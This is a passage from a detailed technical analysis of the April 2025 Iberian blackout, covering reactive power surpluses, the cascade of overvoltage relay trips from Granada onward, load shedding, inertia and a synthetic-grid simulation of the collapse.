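The Spanish government's report lists what operators switched in the half hour before the collapse.

| Reactor | Disconnected | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Villaviciosa, 400 kV | 12:04 | |
| Guadame, 220 kV | 12:04 | 12:27 |
| Rueda, 400 kV | 12:05 | |
| Aragón, 400 kV | 12:05 | |
| Cabra, 400 kV | 12:17 | |
| Peñaflor, 400 kV | 12:21 | 12:27 |
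| Palos, 220 kV | 12:24 | |
| Morata, 400 kV | 12:24 | 12:28 |
| Vitoria, 400 kV | Earlier | 12:26 |
| Guadame, 400 kV | Earlier | 12:27 |

Operators disconnected eight reactors and later connected five. Five of the eight were still off at the end, including Cabra and Palos in Andalusia. The last two disconnections came at 12:24, two minutes after the voltage began to rise, and operators reversed one of them four minutes later. The first listed reconnection was at 12:26. This is roughly the pace to expect from people who have to check the voltage, judge whether the trend will last and then order switching at a particular substation.

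Operators may have stopped connecting reactors at 12:28, with much capacity left, partly because the measures seemed to be working. The government's report says that at 12:30 the voltage was past its peak and falling, at 410 to 420 kV, and ENTSO-E says the reactors helped stabilise it until 12:32. Red Eléctrica, however, says it was still rising at 12:30. If the government's version is right, operators had little reason to connect more reactors just then, and the rise that began at 12:32:00 was a new one. Connecting all the available reactors in advance would also have been risky, because another oscillation might have pulled the voltage below its lower limit, as had happened twice in that half hour.

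The final report concludes that manual voltage control was too slow to stop the new rise in the last 38 seconds, as Albustami and Taha note. It also concludes that only equipment with dynamic control (generators, STATCOMs and direct-current links) could have limited the voltage in that time.

Red Eléctrica says in its press release that the reactors worked correctly and that static devices are the wrong tool to make up for dynamic control that generators failed to provide. The panel, however, counts the reactors' manual operation among the root causes. Both can be right, because a reactor cannot follow a fluctuating voltage, but one that switched on automatically at a set voltage would not have needed an operator's decision.

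### A limit of 435 kV

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, higher than its neighbours allowed. The European guideline on grid operation sets a range of 380 to 420 kV. The trade publication Digital Substation traces Spain's limit to a 1998 procedure, P.O. 1.4. ENTSO-E notes that the Spanish regulator confirmed such values may occur "on occasion", so 435 kV is not quite an everyday limit.

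The highest permitted grid voltage, 435 kV, left little or no margin before plants were allowed to disconnect. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, according to Power Magazine. Those in the 435 kV group therefore had no margin, whereas a grid limit of 420 kV would have given them 15 kV.

Red Eléctrica replies that these figures are minimum requirements. A plant that must stay connected up to 435 kV is not required to disconnect just above that voltage. The company says owners should have set their relays higher, typically by more than 2%, to allow for measurement error, and should have added a suitable delay. But 2% above 435 kV is 443.7 kV, which is more than even the newer plants had to withstand for an hour. For brief excursions, the 2020 order is much stricter and requires plants to tolerate up to 480 kV at the connection point.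 Under these requirements, newer plants had a wide margin for a short spike but little for a sustained rise, and older plants may have had no margin at all.

A lower limit would have changed little in the last minute. The voltage at Olmedilla would have passed 420 kV about 27 seconds into the rise, leaving half a minute before the Granada trip, hardly enough time for an operator to connect one reactor. A lower limit would have mattered more beforehand. At 12:30, voltages were 410 to 420 kV, which seemed safely below the 435 kV limit. A 420 kV limit would have left almost no room, giving operators reason to connect more reactors or start another plant earlier in the day.

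### Lightly loaded lines

The lines added to the surplus as their load fell, because they absorbed less reactive power while their charging continued.

Total exports to France fell from about 1,500 to 450 MW before the Granada trip, while the direct-current link kept sending 1,000 MW. The AC lines across the border must therefore have gone from carrying about 500 MW north to about 550 MW south, with almost no flow at some point in between. Red Eléctrica points out that much of the reduction in output was in the south, at the far end of the country from France, so it also reduced the flow on long chains of lines inside Spain.

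Rising voltage also reduced the load on the lines in another way. Rooftop solar inverters disconnect when the local voltage gets too high, and Power Magazine reports that data from two inverter manufacturers show these disconnections increasing as the transmission voltage rose. The homes and businesses under those panels then draw their power from the grid. Many appliances also use more power at a higher voltage. For homes in summer, Albustami and Taha use the final report's value, in which consumption varies with voltage to the power of 1.2, so a 3% rise in voltage increases consumption by about 3.6%. Both effects make the distribution grids take more power from the transmission grid, which leaves less to flow to the border. The long lines then carry less, and the voltage rises again.

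Red Eléctrica measured an unexpected increase of about 434 MW in the power drawn by the distribution grids during those 57 seconds. It attributes 117 MW to a few identifiable plants and the rest to installations too small for it to observe. The increases appeared in Madrid, Valencia, Alicante, Murcia, Seville, Málaga and elsewhere, so the problem extended beyond the south-west. The company suspects that transformers feeding the distribution grids were still on tap positions chosen for the earlier low voltage, which would have raised the voltage at customers' premises above the level shown by the transmission readings.

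### The part of the rise that the models do not reproduce

All five weaknesses raised the voltage or allowed it to rise, but in the panel's calculations they account for only a small part of the increase. At Granada, the voltage rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel's static models reproduce 3 to 4 kV of this, which leaves roughly four-fifths unexplained.

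A static model calculates the steady state before and after a change. It leaves out how regulators behave in between, and it includes only the changes that investigators know about and enter. Some of the difference could come from unrecorded disconnections of rooftop solar panels, generators drifting back towards an old reactive power setting, or some plants reducing output faster than the records show. The final report describes incomplete and inconsistent data from distribution companies and generators, so the error may lie in the inputs as much as in the method. Something specific to the Granada area is a less likely explanation, because the voltage at Olmedilla and Arroyo de San Serván rose by 15 and 13 kV in the same minute.

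Albustami and Taha's dynamic simulation comes closer to reproducing the rise than the static models do. It combined reduced plant output, rooftop solar disconnections and voltage-dependent consumption, and the typical voltage at its renewable plants rose by about 10 kV in 48 seconds before any of those plants tripped. This suggests that feedback between voltage and the distribution grids could account for much of the rise that the static models miss. The simulation does not establish that this happened in Spain, because its grid is synthetic and the researchers added 1,600 MVAr of injection to create a surplus like the Spanish one.

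In its published conclusion, the panel names no additional cause for the unexplained part of the rise. ENTSO-E attributes the fast rise to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in voltage regulation practices and rapid output reductions. It does not divide the 16 to 17 kV among these factors on its web page or in its presentation of the final report. There is strong evidence that each weakness existed, but weak evidence for how much each contributed. An engineer or a program using the same static models at 12:32 to forecast the next minute would have predicted a rise of a few kilovolts and no emergency.

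## How one overvoltage trip caused the next

The voltage in Spain rose for 57 seconds before any large plant disconnected. At 12:32:57 it reached the trip setting of a relay near Granada. From then on, protection devices added to the rise by disconnecting plants that had been holding the voltage down.

### The feedback loop

Renewable plants in southern Spain were together absorbing about 2,300 MVAr of reactive power. When an overvoltage relay disconnects one of these plants, the plant immediately stops absorbing reactive power. The voltage rises at neighbouring plants, and if one of them is already close to its own threshold, its relay trips too and removes more absorption.

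*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes a second effect. When a plant trips, the lines that carried its active power north become more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further. Red Eléctrica found this pattern after the trips near Badajoz, when imports from France were supplying the north of the country and less power was travelling up from the south.

Overvoltage trips can happen without solar power, and they don't always spread. Examples of both appear in *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, for Iberdrola and Endesa. North Macedonia had a blackout in May 2025 when high voltage at night triggered the overvoltage protection of grid transformers. In Spain, on the evening of 22 April 2025, the voltage at some south-western substations rose by about 20 kV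 in under two minutes and passed 440 kV. Protection disconnected some companies from the transmission grid, but the grid did not collapse. It did collapse six days later, although the first large trip happened at a much lower transmission voltage.

### The Granada trip

The transformer that tripped near Granada connected the 400 kV grid to a 220 kV network, which collected the output of wind, photovoltaic and solar thermal plants. The plants were delivering 355 MW through it and absorbing 165 MVAr. The voltage on the 400 kV side was 417.9 kV. According to Modern Power Systems, the relay that acted was on the 220 kV side.

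A check of transmission voltages would have found no problem, because the reading of 417.9 kV was below Spain's limit of 435 kV and even below the 420 kV limit that applies in most of Europe. Control rooms also run contingency checks, in which software simulates the loss of one grid element at a time and calculates whether the rest stays within limits. The grid would have passed this check for the Granada transformer too, because the voltage after its loss was 424 kV, still below Spain's limit. Digital Substation notes that the grid companies' joint calculations that morning had shown that the grid could survive the loss of any single element.

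The relay was measuring a different voltage. In per unit, the 400 kV side was at 417.9 / 400 = 1.045. Dividing by the transformer's ratio gives the approximate voltage on the plant side. If the relay's threshold was 1.10 per unit (an assumption for this calculation), it would have picked up at any ratio below

1.045 / 1.10 = 0.95

So a tap position 5% away from nominal is enough to explain the trip. The plants were drawing 165 MVAr through the transformer, which lowers the voltage on the plant side, so the real ratio or the trip threshold was probably somewhat lower.

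Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's tap was still set for the low voltages of the oscillations, when the 220 kV side needed a boost, and that the tap changer could not keep up with the later rise. EPRI also considers a fast rise on the 400 kV side the most likely reason for the high voltage on the 220 kV side. It gives typical delays of 10 to 60 seconds before a tap changer's first step, while some transmission voltages rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. Red Eléctrica and EPRI's clients disagree about who was to blame, so the agreement between Red Eléctrica and EPRI on this point carries some weight, though both present the explanation as an inference. Red Eléctrica offers a similar explanation for the railway transformers that tripped in Zaragoza province that morning.

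In the last minute, the 400 kV voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV, or about 0.041 per unit. If the tap did not move during that minute, a ratio of 0.95 means that the plant-side voltage rose by about 0.043 per unit, so the relay started the minute no more than that far below its threshold. Someone who knew the tap position and the relay setting could have seen at 12:32:00 that a rise of 17 kV would disconnect 355 MW.

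The plants could do little to control the voltage on their 220 kV network because they ran at a fixed power factor. EPRI adds that many Spanish renewable plants connect to the 400 kV grid through third-party substations, where voltage control is not always coordinated. Red Eléctrica's responsibility ends on the 400 kV side of such a substation, and the overvoltage relay may be on the other side.

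### A test for whether a trip spreads

Albustami and Taha give a formula for whether the loss of one plant will make the relay at another pick up:

K = (S × Q) / (n × h)

Q is the reactive power that the lost plant was absorbing. S is the rise in transmission voltage at the neighbouring plant for each MVAr of lost absorption, so it is large for plants that are electrically close. Multiplying Q by S and dividing by n, the ratio of the neighbour's transformer, gives the voltage rise at the neighbour's relay. K is the share of the neighbour's overvoltage margin, h, that this rise uses up. The relay picks up when K reaches 1.

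Here is an illustrative example, with a sensitivity and margins that do not come from the Spanish grid. Let S be 0.006 per unit per 100 MVAr, let Q be the 165 MVAr lost at Granada, and let n be 1. The voltage at the neighbour's relay rises by

0.006 × 1.65 = 0.0099 per unit

or about 4 kV on a 400 kV scale. A plant with a margin of 0.008 has K = 1.24, so its relay picks up. A plant with a margin of 0.020 has K = 0.50 and stays connected.

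The plant with the larger margin can still trip. If the plant with the smaller margin was absorbing 180 MVAr when it tripped, its loss raises the voltage by another 0.0108 per unit at the same sensitivity, which is 0.54 of the remaining plant's original margin. That plant's total is now 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04, so its relay also picks up, though neither earlier trip would have been enough alone. Albustami and Taha predict a cascade by repeating this addition. For each remaining relay, they add up the K values of everything that has tripped, count the plant as tripped if the total has reached 1, and repeat until no more relays reach 1. The sum tends to overestimate how far the cascade spreads, because the voltage rises do not all peak at the same moment.

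Judging by the Granada measurements, 0.006 is a reasonable order of magnitude for S. When the transformer tripped, the local voltage rose from 417.9 to 424 kV, or 0.015 per unit, for a loss of 165 MVAr. That is about 0.009 per 100 MVAr, which probably overstates the effect of the reactive power alone, because the loss of 355 MW also reduced the load on the lines and the voltage was already rising. The sensitivity would have been lower at more distant plants.

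Operators are least likely to know h, the margin below the trip threshold. If they know only that a transformer's ratio lies between 0.95 and 1.00, then with the transmission grid at 417.9 kV and a threshold of 1.10, the margin could be anything from practically zero to 0.055 per unit. For the same disturbance of 0.0099, K could then be anywhere from about 40 down to 0.18. Albustami and Taha therefore use the worst case. If the data do not guarantee a positive margin, their method labels the plant as having insufficient data and does not certify it as safe. The method cannot check a relay that is missing from the settings database, and better software cannot fix that.

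### What a relay delay changes

The formula describes the instant after a trip, before any voltage control has responded. A relay without a delay acts on the voltage at that instant. For a relay with a delay, Albustami and Taha replace the peak voltage rise with the highest level that the rise stays at or above for the whole delay.

At the plant with a margin of 0.008, a voltage jump of 0.0099 trips an instantaneous relay at once, even if nearby inverters in voltage control mode bring the rise down to 0.005 within 0.3 seconds. A relay with a half-second delay doesn't trip in that case, provided its timer resets as soon as the voltage is back under the threshold. If the timer resets only below 98% of the threshold, it keeps running and the plant disconnects half a second after the jump.

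When voltage keeps rising, a delay only postpones the trip unless other equipment absorbs more reactive power in the meantime. Southern Spain was close to having no such help, with conventional plants absorbing just 74 MVAr before the final rise. Longer delays would have prevented trips on brief spikes, but would probably have helped less during the sustained rise.

Relay delays make it harder to reconstruct which trip caused which, including in the sequence after Granada, because the relay that trips last may have been the first to detect the overvoltage.

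### From Granada to Seville

Red Eléctrica lists each disconnection and judges some "inappropriate", usually because the voltage at the connection point was within the range the plant had to withstand.

| Time | What disconnected | Loss | Red Eléctrica's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada, transformer shared by several plants | 355 MW | Inappropriate |
| 12:33:16.460 | Badajoz, line from a group of plants | 582 MW | Inappropriate for the solar thermal plants |
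| 12:33:16.820 | Badajoz, solar plant at another substation | 145 MW | Inappropriate |
| 12:33:17.368 | Segovia, three wind farms | 23 MW | None, no data from the connection point |
| 12:33:17.448 | Badajoz, more solar at the first substation | 118 MW | None given separately |
| 12:33:17.475 | Huelva, a wind farm and a solar plant | 34 MW | None, no data from the connection point |
| 12:33:17.708 | Seville, link to a collector substation | 550 MW | Inappropriate |
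| 12:33:17.908 | Cáceres, solar plant | 37.5 MW | Inappropriate |
| 12:33:17.948 | Badajoz, solar plant on the 220 kV grid | 72 MW | None, no data from the connection point |

The disconnections that Red Eléctrica calls inappropriate account for up to 1,670 of the 1,917 MW in the table. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the evidence for Badajoz is weak. Red Eléctrica judges the voltage there from control-room readings and measurements at a different substation, and the trip itself may have distorted the expert panel's reading of 435.4 kV.

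The 19 seconds between the Granada and Badajoz trips are too long for a simple chain in which each trip immediately causes the next, since most of the relay delays discussed so far are a second or less. Red Eléctrica also describes the voltage at the Badajoz substation as nearly steady during that interval. The Granada trip raised the voltage and reduced the margin elsewhere, but something else must have triggered the Badajoz trip, such as a further small rise or a relay with a much longer delay. The panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in this phase, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*.

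The timing after Badajoz fits the feedback loop much better. Seven more disconnections followed within a second and a half of the first Badajoz trip. Two of them, the 118 MW in Badajoz and the 34 MW in Huelva, came almost exactly one second after that trip. Relays with a one-second delay would produce this pattern, but it could also be a coincidence, and some owners had no fault records to show which it was.

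Three shared connections, at Granada, Badajoz and Seville, account for 1,487 MW, or 78% of the total in the table. In the K test, Q for a shared transformer or line is the combined absorption of all the plants behind it, so one relay can remove more absorption at once than the loss of any single plant could. At Seville, the command came from the generation end, which also signalled the transmission end to open.

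The transmission grid's own overvoltage protection played almost no part. Red Eléctrica recorded only two such trips on its lines, both after Spain had begun to lose synchronism. One followed a measurement error near Madrid, and the other came when the voltage passed 480 kV.

### Relays that worked as set, and settings that were wrong

A relay that trips at its set voltage after its set delay has worked correctly, even if the settings were badly chosen. The expert panel mostly criticized the settings. Power Magazine reports that the threshold at some plants was below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, and that some relays tripped instantly where a delay would have let a spike pass. Enlit World reports that some relays measured the voltage at a point away from the grid connection. According to Digital Substation and T&D World, the panel counted at least ten disconnections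 that did not meet the requirements.

The Cáceres plant looks like a clear case of a wrong protection setting. Under the 2020 ministerial order, a plant connected to the 220 kV grid must withstand 253 kV for at least 60 minutes and 264 kV briefly. The owner said the voltage had stayed below 253 kV, but the plant disconnected anyway. If the order applied to this plant, as Red Eléctrica assumes, its protection acted too early.

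The Granada trip is harder to judge. Red Eléctrica calls it incorrect because the voltage at the connection point, where the requirement applies, was within limits. But the relay was on the 220 kV side of the transformer, and if the voltage there really was too high, it may have protected the equipment as intended. The transformer's tap position determines how much the two voltages differ.

Changing the relay's threshold does not always resolve the conflict. Suppose a plant must stay connected at 440 kV, or 1.10 per unit, and its transformer is at a ratio of 0.95. The plant side is then at about 1.16 per unit, or 255 kV on a 220 kV network. Raising the threshold above that could expose the equipment to more voltage than it can withstand for long. A longer relay delay for moderate overvoltages gives the tap changer time to correct the ratio, and EPRI notes that tap changers can also skip their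 own waiting time when the voltage is extreme. The relay's threshold and delay therefore have to match the tap changer's behavior. ENTSO-E found that the voltage control design in some of these local networks did not meet the grid's needs.

Correct settings would not have kept every plant connected. During the third group of trips, the transmission voltage passed 435 kV, and some older plants were not required to stay connected above that level. Any that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which added to the cascade even if their relays were set correctly. Wrong settings therefore explain the early trips better than the later ones.

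Bialek suggests that engineers had paid so little attention to this because they have traditionally regarded low voltage as the main danger. Connection rules require wind and solar plants to stay connected through the sudden voltage drops that short circuits cause. High voltage has received much less research.

### Rooftop solar

Household inverters also have overvoltage protection, and they sit behind even more transformers than a large plant does. The panel found that small solar installations can be sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission voltage is normal, according to T&D World. This resembles what happened at Granada, because the local voltage depends on transformer tap positions that the transmission operator does not see.

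pv magazine reports that the distribution companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW. Most of what investigators know about rooftop solar trips comes from aggregate figures that two inverter manufacturers volunteered.

The link between those figures and the transmission voltage is good evidence that the trips happened, but it can't be used to work out how many megawatts they removed. Some of the 317 MW rise in net load before the Granada trip may have been extra consumption caused by the higher voltage. Spanish demand was about 25,000 MW. If all of it varied with voltage to the power of 1.2, the panel's value for homes in summer, an average voltage rise of 1% at customers' premises would add about 300 MW even if no rooftop solar disconnected. This estimate is probably too high because much of the demand was not in homes, but rooftop solar's share of the rise could still lie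 anywhere in a wide range.

Rooftop trips, unlike those at Granada or Badajoz, raise the voltage mainly by reducing the power carried by the long lines to the border. In a K test they would appear as a background disturbance that reduces every relay's margin. Albustami and Taha suggest entering such unseen generation as an estimated range at each substation.

Narrowing that range after the event takes a lot of work. In February 2025, a fault in Sri Lanka caused large numbers of solar inverters on the distribution grid to disconnect, and 22 million people lost power. According to EPRI, the grid owner went door to door collecting event logs from thousands of inverters to find out why.

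## Why the emergency defences failed and what would have stopped the cascade

By 12:33:18, only automatic defences could act in time. The defence plans of Spain and Portugal, which mainly disconnect consumers when frequency falls, activated about a second later. Both grids collapsed even though the plans worked as designed.

### Shedding load when the voltage is already high

The Spanish plan first disconnects the pumps at pumped-storage hydropower plants, which can stop without cutting off anyone's supply. According to Red Eléctrica, the plan disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps when the frequency reached 49.5 Hz and another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz. From 49 Hz, it disconnected industrial customers on the transmission grid, about 1,400 MW in total, and then blocks of consumers on the distribution grids.

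The two pump steps alone roughly matched the 2,500 MW of generation lost by 12:33:18. But plants kept disconnecting while the plan was cutting consumption. A gas plant in the Valencia region tripped when the frequency was 49.5 Hz, although the voltage at its substation was only 419.6 kV, and the grid lost its voltage control too. The frequency had fallen to 47.79 Hz when the first nuclear unit tripped.

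*Iberian blackout*, a slide presentation (Bialek, 2026), describes two ways that load shedding raises the voltage. First, most consumers' equipment contains motors and other coils, so it absorbs reactive power. A district that draws 100 MW at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 20 MVAr, and the grid loses that absorption when a relay disconnects the district. Second, the lines that supplied the district carry less current, so they absorb less reactive power while their capacitance continues to produce it.

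Spain therefore had too little active power and too much reactive power. Disconnecting consumers would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

Investigators link load shedding to higher voltage. The final report found overvoltages across the grid both before and during the shedding, according to Albustami and Taha. Red Eléctrica adds that shedding spread the voltage problem from the south to the northern half of the country. The Spanish government's committee concluded only that shedding may have contributed to the surge, as reported in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Load shedding cannot have started the cascade, because it began only after the trips at Granada, Badajoz and Seville, but it affected whether the peninsula's grid could survive on its own after separating from France.

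Shedding a district can also disconnect its solar panels. Suppose a district consumes 40 MW and its rooftop panels produce 15 MW. The grid supplies the other 25 MW, so disconnecting the district relieves the grid by 25 MW rather than 40. If the panels produce 50 MW, the district is exporting 10 MW, and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. A relay with reverse-power blocking can avoid this by checking the direction of the power flow before it acts. The blackout happened shortly after midday on a sunny day, when this effect is likely to be large, but distribution companies had few detailed recordings to measure it with.

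### The direct-current link to France

At the peak of Spain's imports, the AC lines from France were bringing in 4,609 MW while the direct-current link, still in constant-power mode, sent 1,000 MW to France. Once the AC lines opened, Spanish and Portuguese generators had to supply the peninsula's consumption plus the 1,000 MW. The link had no function to reduce its exports when frequency fell. Red Eléctrica says RTE declined to activate one at the design stage.

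Red Eléctrica's presentation *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) reports the company's simulation of the incident with the link in its other mode, in which it imitates an AC line. The cascade still happened, more than 12,000 MW of generation disconnected within five seconds, and Spain still lost synchronism. The link would in any case have returned to constant power automatically after three seconds. Red Eléctrica had agreed to the change of mode, so it has an interest in this result. The result is still plausible, because an extra 1,000 MW is a serious burden for an isolated grid but small beside 12,000 MW of lost generation. The simulation did not test a link that responds to frequency.

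### What the defence plans were built for

The expert panel concluded that engineers had designed the defence plans mainly for a shortage of generation, and that the plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse", as Power Magazine quotes the report. The panel did not fault the way the plans operated, but it has since recommended changes to them. ENTSO-E also says the plans failed because the blackout was an overvoltage event.

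Red Eléctrica also argues that protection could not have saved the rest of the grid by cutting off the affected region. The Spanish grid is densely interconnected, and nobody could know in advance which substations an overvoltage would reach. Even after a separation, the remaining grid might have had its own imbalance and collapsed later. EPRI calls this kind of deliberate separation very risky and difficult to design, but still considers it possible as an extreme option.

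### More capacity to absorb reactive power

The panel also simulated the event under different conditions. According to Power Magazine, larger reactive power margins, meaning more unused capacity to absorb reactive power, could have prevented the cascade. The magazine's account does not state how many MVAr the panel added, where, or how fast the equipment responded. The result is therefore good evidence of what the grid lacked, but not of how much capacity to install. The panel's static models also reproduce only about a fifth of the voltage rise at Granada, so a margin sized to the modelled rise could be far too small.

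Red Eléctrica simulated a narrower change, in which conventional plants absorbed the reactive power that procedure P.O. 7.4 required of them. In the simulation, only the plants that tripped incorrectly disconnected, and Spain stayed synchronised with France. If these are the trips that the company's report calls inappropriate, the simulated grid survived a loss of up to about 1,670 MW.

This result places the blame on the generators rather than on the company that scheduled them, so it needs independent confirmation. The published graphs start at 12:33:17.568, after the Granada and Badajoz trips, and the presentation does not show how fast the simulated plants responded. But the result agrees with the panel's on the main point, that more absorption by the southern conventional plants before the final rise would have left the remaining plants further from their trip thresholds.

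### Whether more inertia would have helped

Engineers often express inertia as a time, H, which is the energy stored in the rotating machines divided by their rated power. If a separate grid suddenly loses an amount of generation ΔP, its frequency starts to fall at the rate

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is 50 Hz and S is the total rating of the machines. With S = 25,000 MVA and H = 2.5 seconds, a loss of 2,500 MW makes the frequency fall by 1 Hz per second. Doubling the inertia halves that rate.

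Sources describe Spain's inertia that day differently. Red Eléctrica (2025) said in its June press release that it was above the level ENTSO-E recommends, and Bialek calls it more than adequate. In *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026) estimate the peninsula's inertia at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds, near the bottom of the 2.5 to 4 seconds projected for continental Europe in 2025. These descriptions are compatible, since a grid can meet the recommended minimum and still have less inertia than its neighbours.

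The panel found that much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula in step. Power Magazine attributes this to the rapid loss of synchronising torque, the restoring effect between regions, as generators disconnected. That explanation takes the cascade of trips as given, and Power Magazine does not report which inertia values the panel tried.

The formula for power flow between two regions makes the finding credible. AC lines can import at most V₁V₂/X, where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at each end and X is the reactance between them. This limit does not depend on inertia. If the peninsula needs more power than that, inertia affects only how long its machines take to slip out of step. For a constant shortage, the time to fall behind by a given angle grows with the square root of the inertia, so four times the inertia would roughly double it. On 28 April, about five seconds passed between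 the first Badajoz trip and the opening of the AC lines. Ten seconds would still have been too short for an operator to connect a reactor, and plants would have kept tripping in the meantime.

Wang and colleagues make the strongest opposing case. They accept that high voltage caused the first trips, but argue that frequency and synchronism determined whether a regional failure became a blackout. In their simulation of the European grid, a sudden loss of 1,916 MW in south-western Spain made the frequency deviate by more than 1 Hz in Spain but much less in France. The deviations shrank considerably when they used inverters that imitate rotating machines to raise solar and wind plants' share of the peninsula's inertia from 4.6% to 59.4%. Adding ten lines near the French border had a similar effect. Quadrupling the inertia slowed the spread of the disturbance to 36% of its original speed.

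These results show that a grid with more inertia handles a given loss of generation better, but not that the loss would have stopped at 1,916 MW, because the simulation starts with that loss already complete. The same article's cost comparison averages frequency deviations over only the first two seconds, the measure that favours inertia most. Even so, spending $1.7 billion on artificial inertia alone reduces the average deviation by 9%, while splitting the same sum between inertia and cross-border lines reduces it by 23%.

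The argument for running more conventional plants is stronger than the argument for inertia, although people often treat them as the same. A gas or hydropower unit adds inertia, but it also has a voltage regulator that can make it absorb more reactive power in under a second. EPRI reports that fewer large synchronous generators were scheduled for voltage control that day than on any other day of 2025, and that 15 gas units had left the grid between 08:00 and 10:00. Bialek counts ten conventional plants providing dynamic voltage control, mainly in the centre and north. Rouco lists the low synchronous generation in the south and centre among the causes. EPRI and Rouco worked for companies that own such plants, but Bialek's account supports the same argument.

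Another plant in Andalusia could well have helped if its regulator worked and it had capacity left to absorb reactive power. EPRI notes that operators elsewhere often use hydropower units in such conditions because the units start quickly. Batteries, STATCOMs and solar plants in voltage control mode could also have absorbed the reactive power.

### A simulated cascade on a 2,000-node grid

Albustami and Taha used a synthetic grid to run the most detailed public test of which conditions were necessary for the collapse. A 431-node area of the grid represents the peninsula, and 21 lines and transformers connect it to the rest.

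The first version of the model included only modest changes to the area, such as energising extra lines and cutting exports. In 57 simulations of this version and its variants, at most four renewable plants tripped, and the area never separated. Overvoltage relays and a few unhelpful operator actions were therefore not enough to cause a collapse in the model.

The researchers then made conditions more like those in Spain. They ran 26 renewable plants, with a total output of 5,450 MW, at fixed power factor and left only 12 synchronous generators running. They weakened the connection to the neighbours by multiplying its impedance by 15, and added rooftop solar equal to 15% of consumption. They also injected 1,600 MVAr to create a surplus of reactive power. At the most exposed plant, the voltage at the relay started 0.01 per unit below the threshold of 1.10. Most plants' relays tripped after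 one second above that threshold, or after 0.16 seconds above 1.20.

The only disturbance imposed on the model was a 708 MW cut in the plants' output over 48 seconds, matching the reductions by large and small renewable plants in Spain. The model's controls and relays produced everything after that.

| Time from the start | Event in the main run |
|---|---|
| 14.2 s | The voltage at the relay of a plant named after Seville reaches 1.10 |
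| 15.2 s | The plant trips, removing 527 MW and 173 MVAr of absorption |
| By 16.9 s | Another 14 plants have tripped, for a total loss of 2,870 MW |
| 19.2 s | Protection separates the area from its neighbours |
| 19.7 to 20.2 s | Load shedding disconnects 6,600 MW of consumption |
| 20.3 s | The simulation stops during the collapse, with the frequency down to 46.3 Hz |

Separation came 4.1 seconds after the first trip. In the last half second, as load shedding disconnected consumers, the voltage at the plants rose to 1.31 per unit, and the ten remaining renewable plants and eight synchronous generators tripped on overvoltage. The frequency relays had disconnected more than twice as much consumption as the renewable generation that had been lost by 16.9 seconds, but the area still ran short of power.

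Albustami and Taha then repeated the run, changing one condition each time. In the table, "never" means not within the 100 seconds simulated.

| Change | First plant trips | Plant output lost before separation | Area separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 15.2 s | 3,209 MW | 19.2 s |
| No cut in renewable output | Never | None | Never |
| Renewable plants in voltage control mode | Never | None | Never |
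| Reactive absorption stays when a plant trips | 15.2 s | 1,782 MW | 55.1 s |
| No added 1,600 MVAr surplus | 22.9 s | 1,737 MW | 40.2 s |
| No overvoltage relays at the plants | Never | None | 84.2 s |
| Starting margin of 0.02 instead of 0.01 | 22.7 s | 2,597 MW | 32.7 s |
| Starting margin of 0.04 | 79.5 s | 310 MW | 81.7 s |
| Connection impedance multiplied by 10, not 15 | 17.1 s | 1,800 MW | 35.1 s |
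| Plant relays wait only 50 milliseconds | 14.2 s | 5,253 MW | 16.5 s |

The variant that preserves absorption is the clearest test of the feedback loop. Plants still disconnect and the grid still loses their active power, but it keeps the reactive absorption they were providing. The first cascade then stops after five plants, within three seconds. A real plant cannot keep absorbing reactive power after it disconnects, but a nearby STATCOM with enough spare capacity could replace the lost absorption.

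Without the added surplus of 1,600 MVAr, the model's synchronous generators start by injecting 2,270 MVAr in total instead of 120, so they have the spare capacity to lower the voltage a long way by injecting less. The first cascade ends after three plants disconnect. This run is probably the closest the model comes to a Spanish grid with more reactors connected beforehand. The surplus removed is well below the 2,700 MVAr of reactors that were out of service.

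In both of those runs, and in the run without plant relays, the area still separates later because an oscillation between it and its neighbours grows over many cycles. Without plant relays, the separated area survives. These results show that a grid can lose synchronism without an overvoltage cascade, and that the separated part is much more likely to survive if its power plants stay connected. They do not justify removing the relays, which protect equipment, and 689 MW of rooftop solar still disconnects without them.

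The researchers list four differences between their model and the real event. Voltage rises more slowly in the model than it did in Spain. This matters most for the successful variants, because controls that cope with a slow rise might not cope with a faster one. The Seville plant trips first in the model, whereas Granada tripped first in Spain. When the researchers put Granada closest to its threshold, it tripped first, and the area separated after 9 seconds instead of 4.1. The modelled area also has a stronger connection to its neighbours than Spain has. A stiffer connection makes regions swing faster, and the area swings against its neighbours at 0.47 Hz, compared with 0.2 Hz for the peninsula. The model also loses generation faster, with 2,870 MW gone within 1.8 seconds of the first trip, whereas Spain lost 727 MW and then 928 MW over a similar period.

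### Which changes stopped the cascade and which delayed it

Only two single changes in the table prevented both the plant trips and the separation: putting the renewable plants in voltage control mode, and leaving out the 708 MW cut in their output. The plants and the surplus were otherwise the same, so the fixed power factor made an ordinary reduction in output dangerous. With voltage control, however, the highest relay voltage stayed below 1.099, just under the threshold of 1.10, and Spain's faster rise might have pushed it to the threshold.

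In the researchers' model, replacing lost absorption or removing the reactive surplus stopped the first cascade but did not keep the area connected. Larger reactive margins were more effective in the panel's simulations. The difference may come from the later oscillation in the researchers' model, which could be partly due to the standard regulator settings they gave 327 machines.

Wider relay margins and stronger connections to the neighbours mostly just delayed the collapse. A margin of 0.04 postponed the first trip by more than a minute, long enough for an operator to connect a reactor, but the simulation did not include that step and the area eventually separated. Albustami and Taha did not vary inertia on its own. Based on the panel's result, more inertia would also only delay a collapse, probably by a few seconds.

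## What the records leave unknown and who is held responsible

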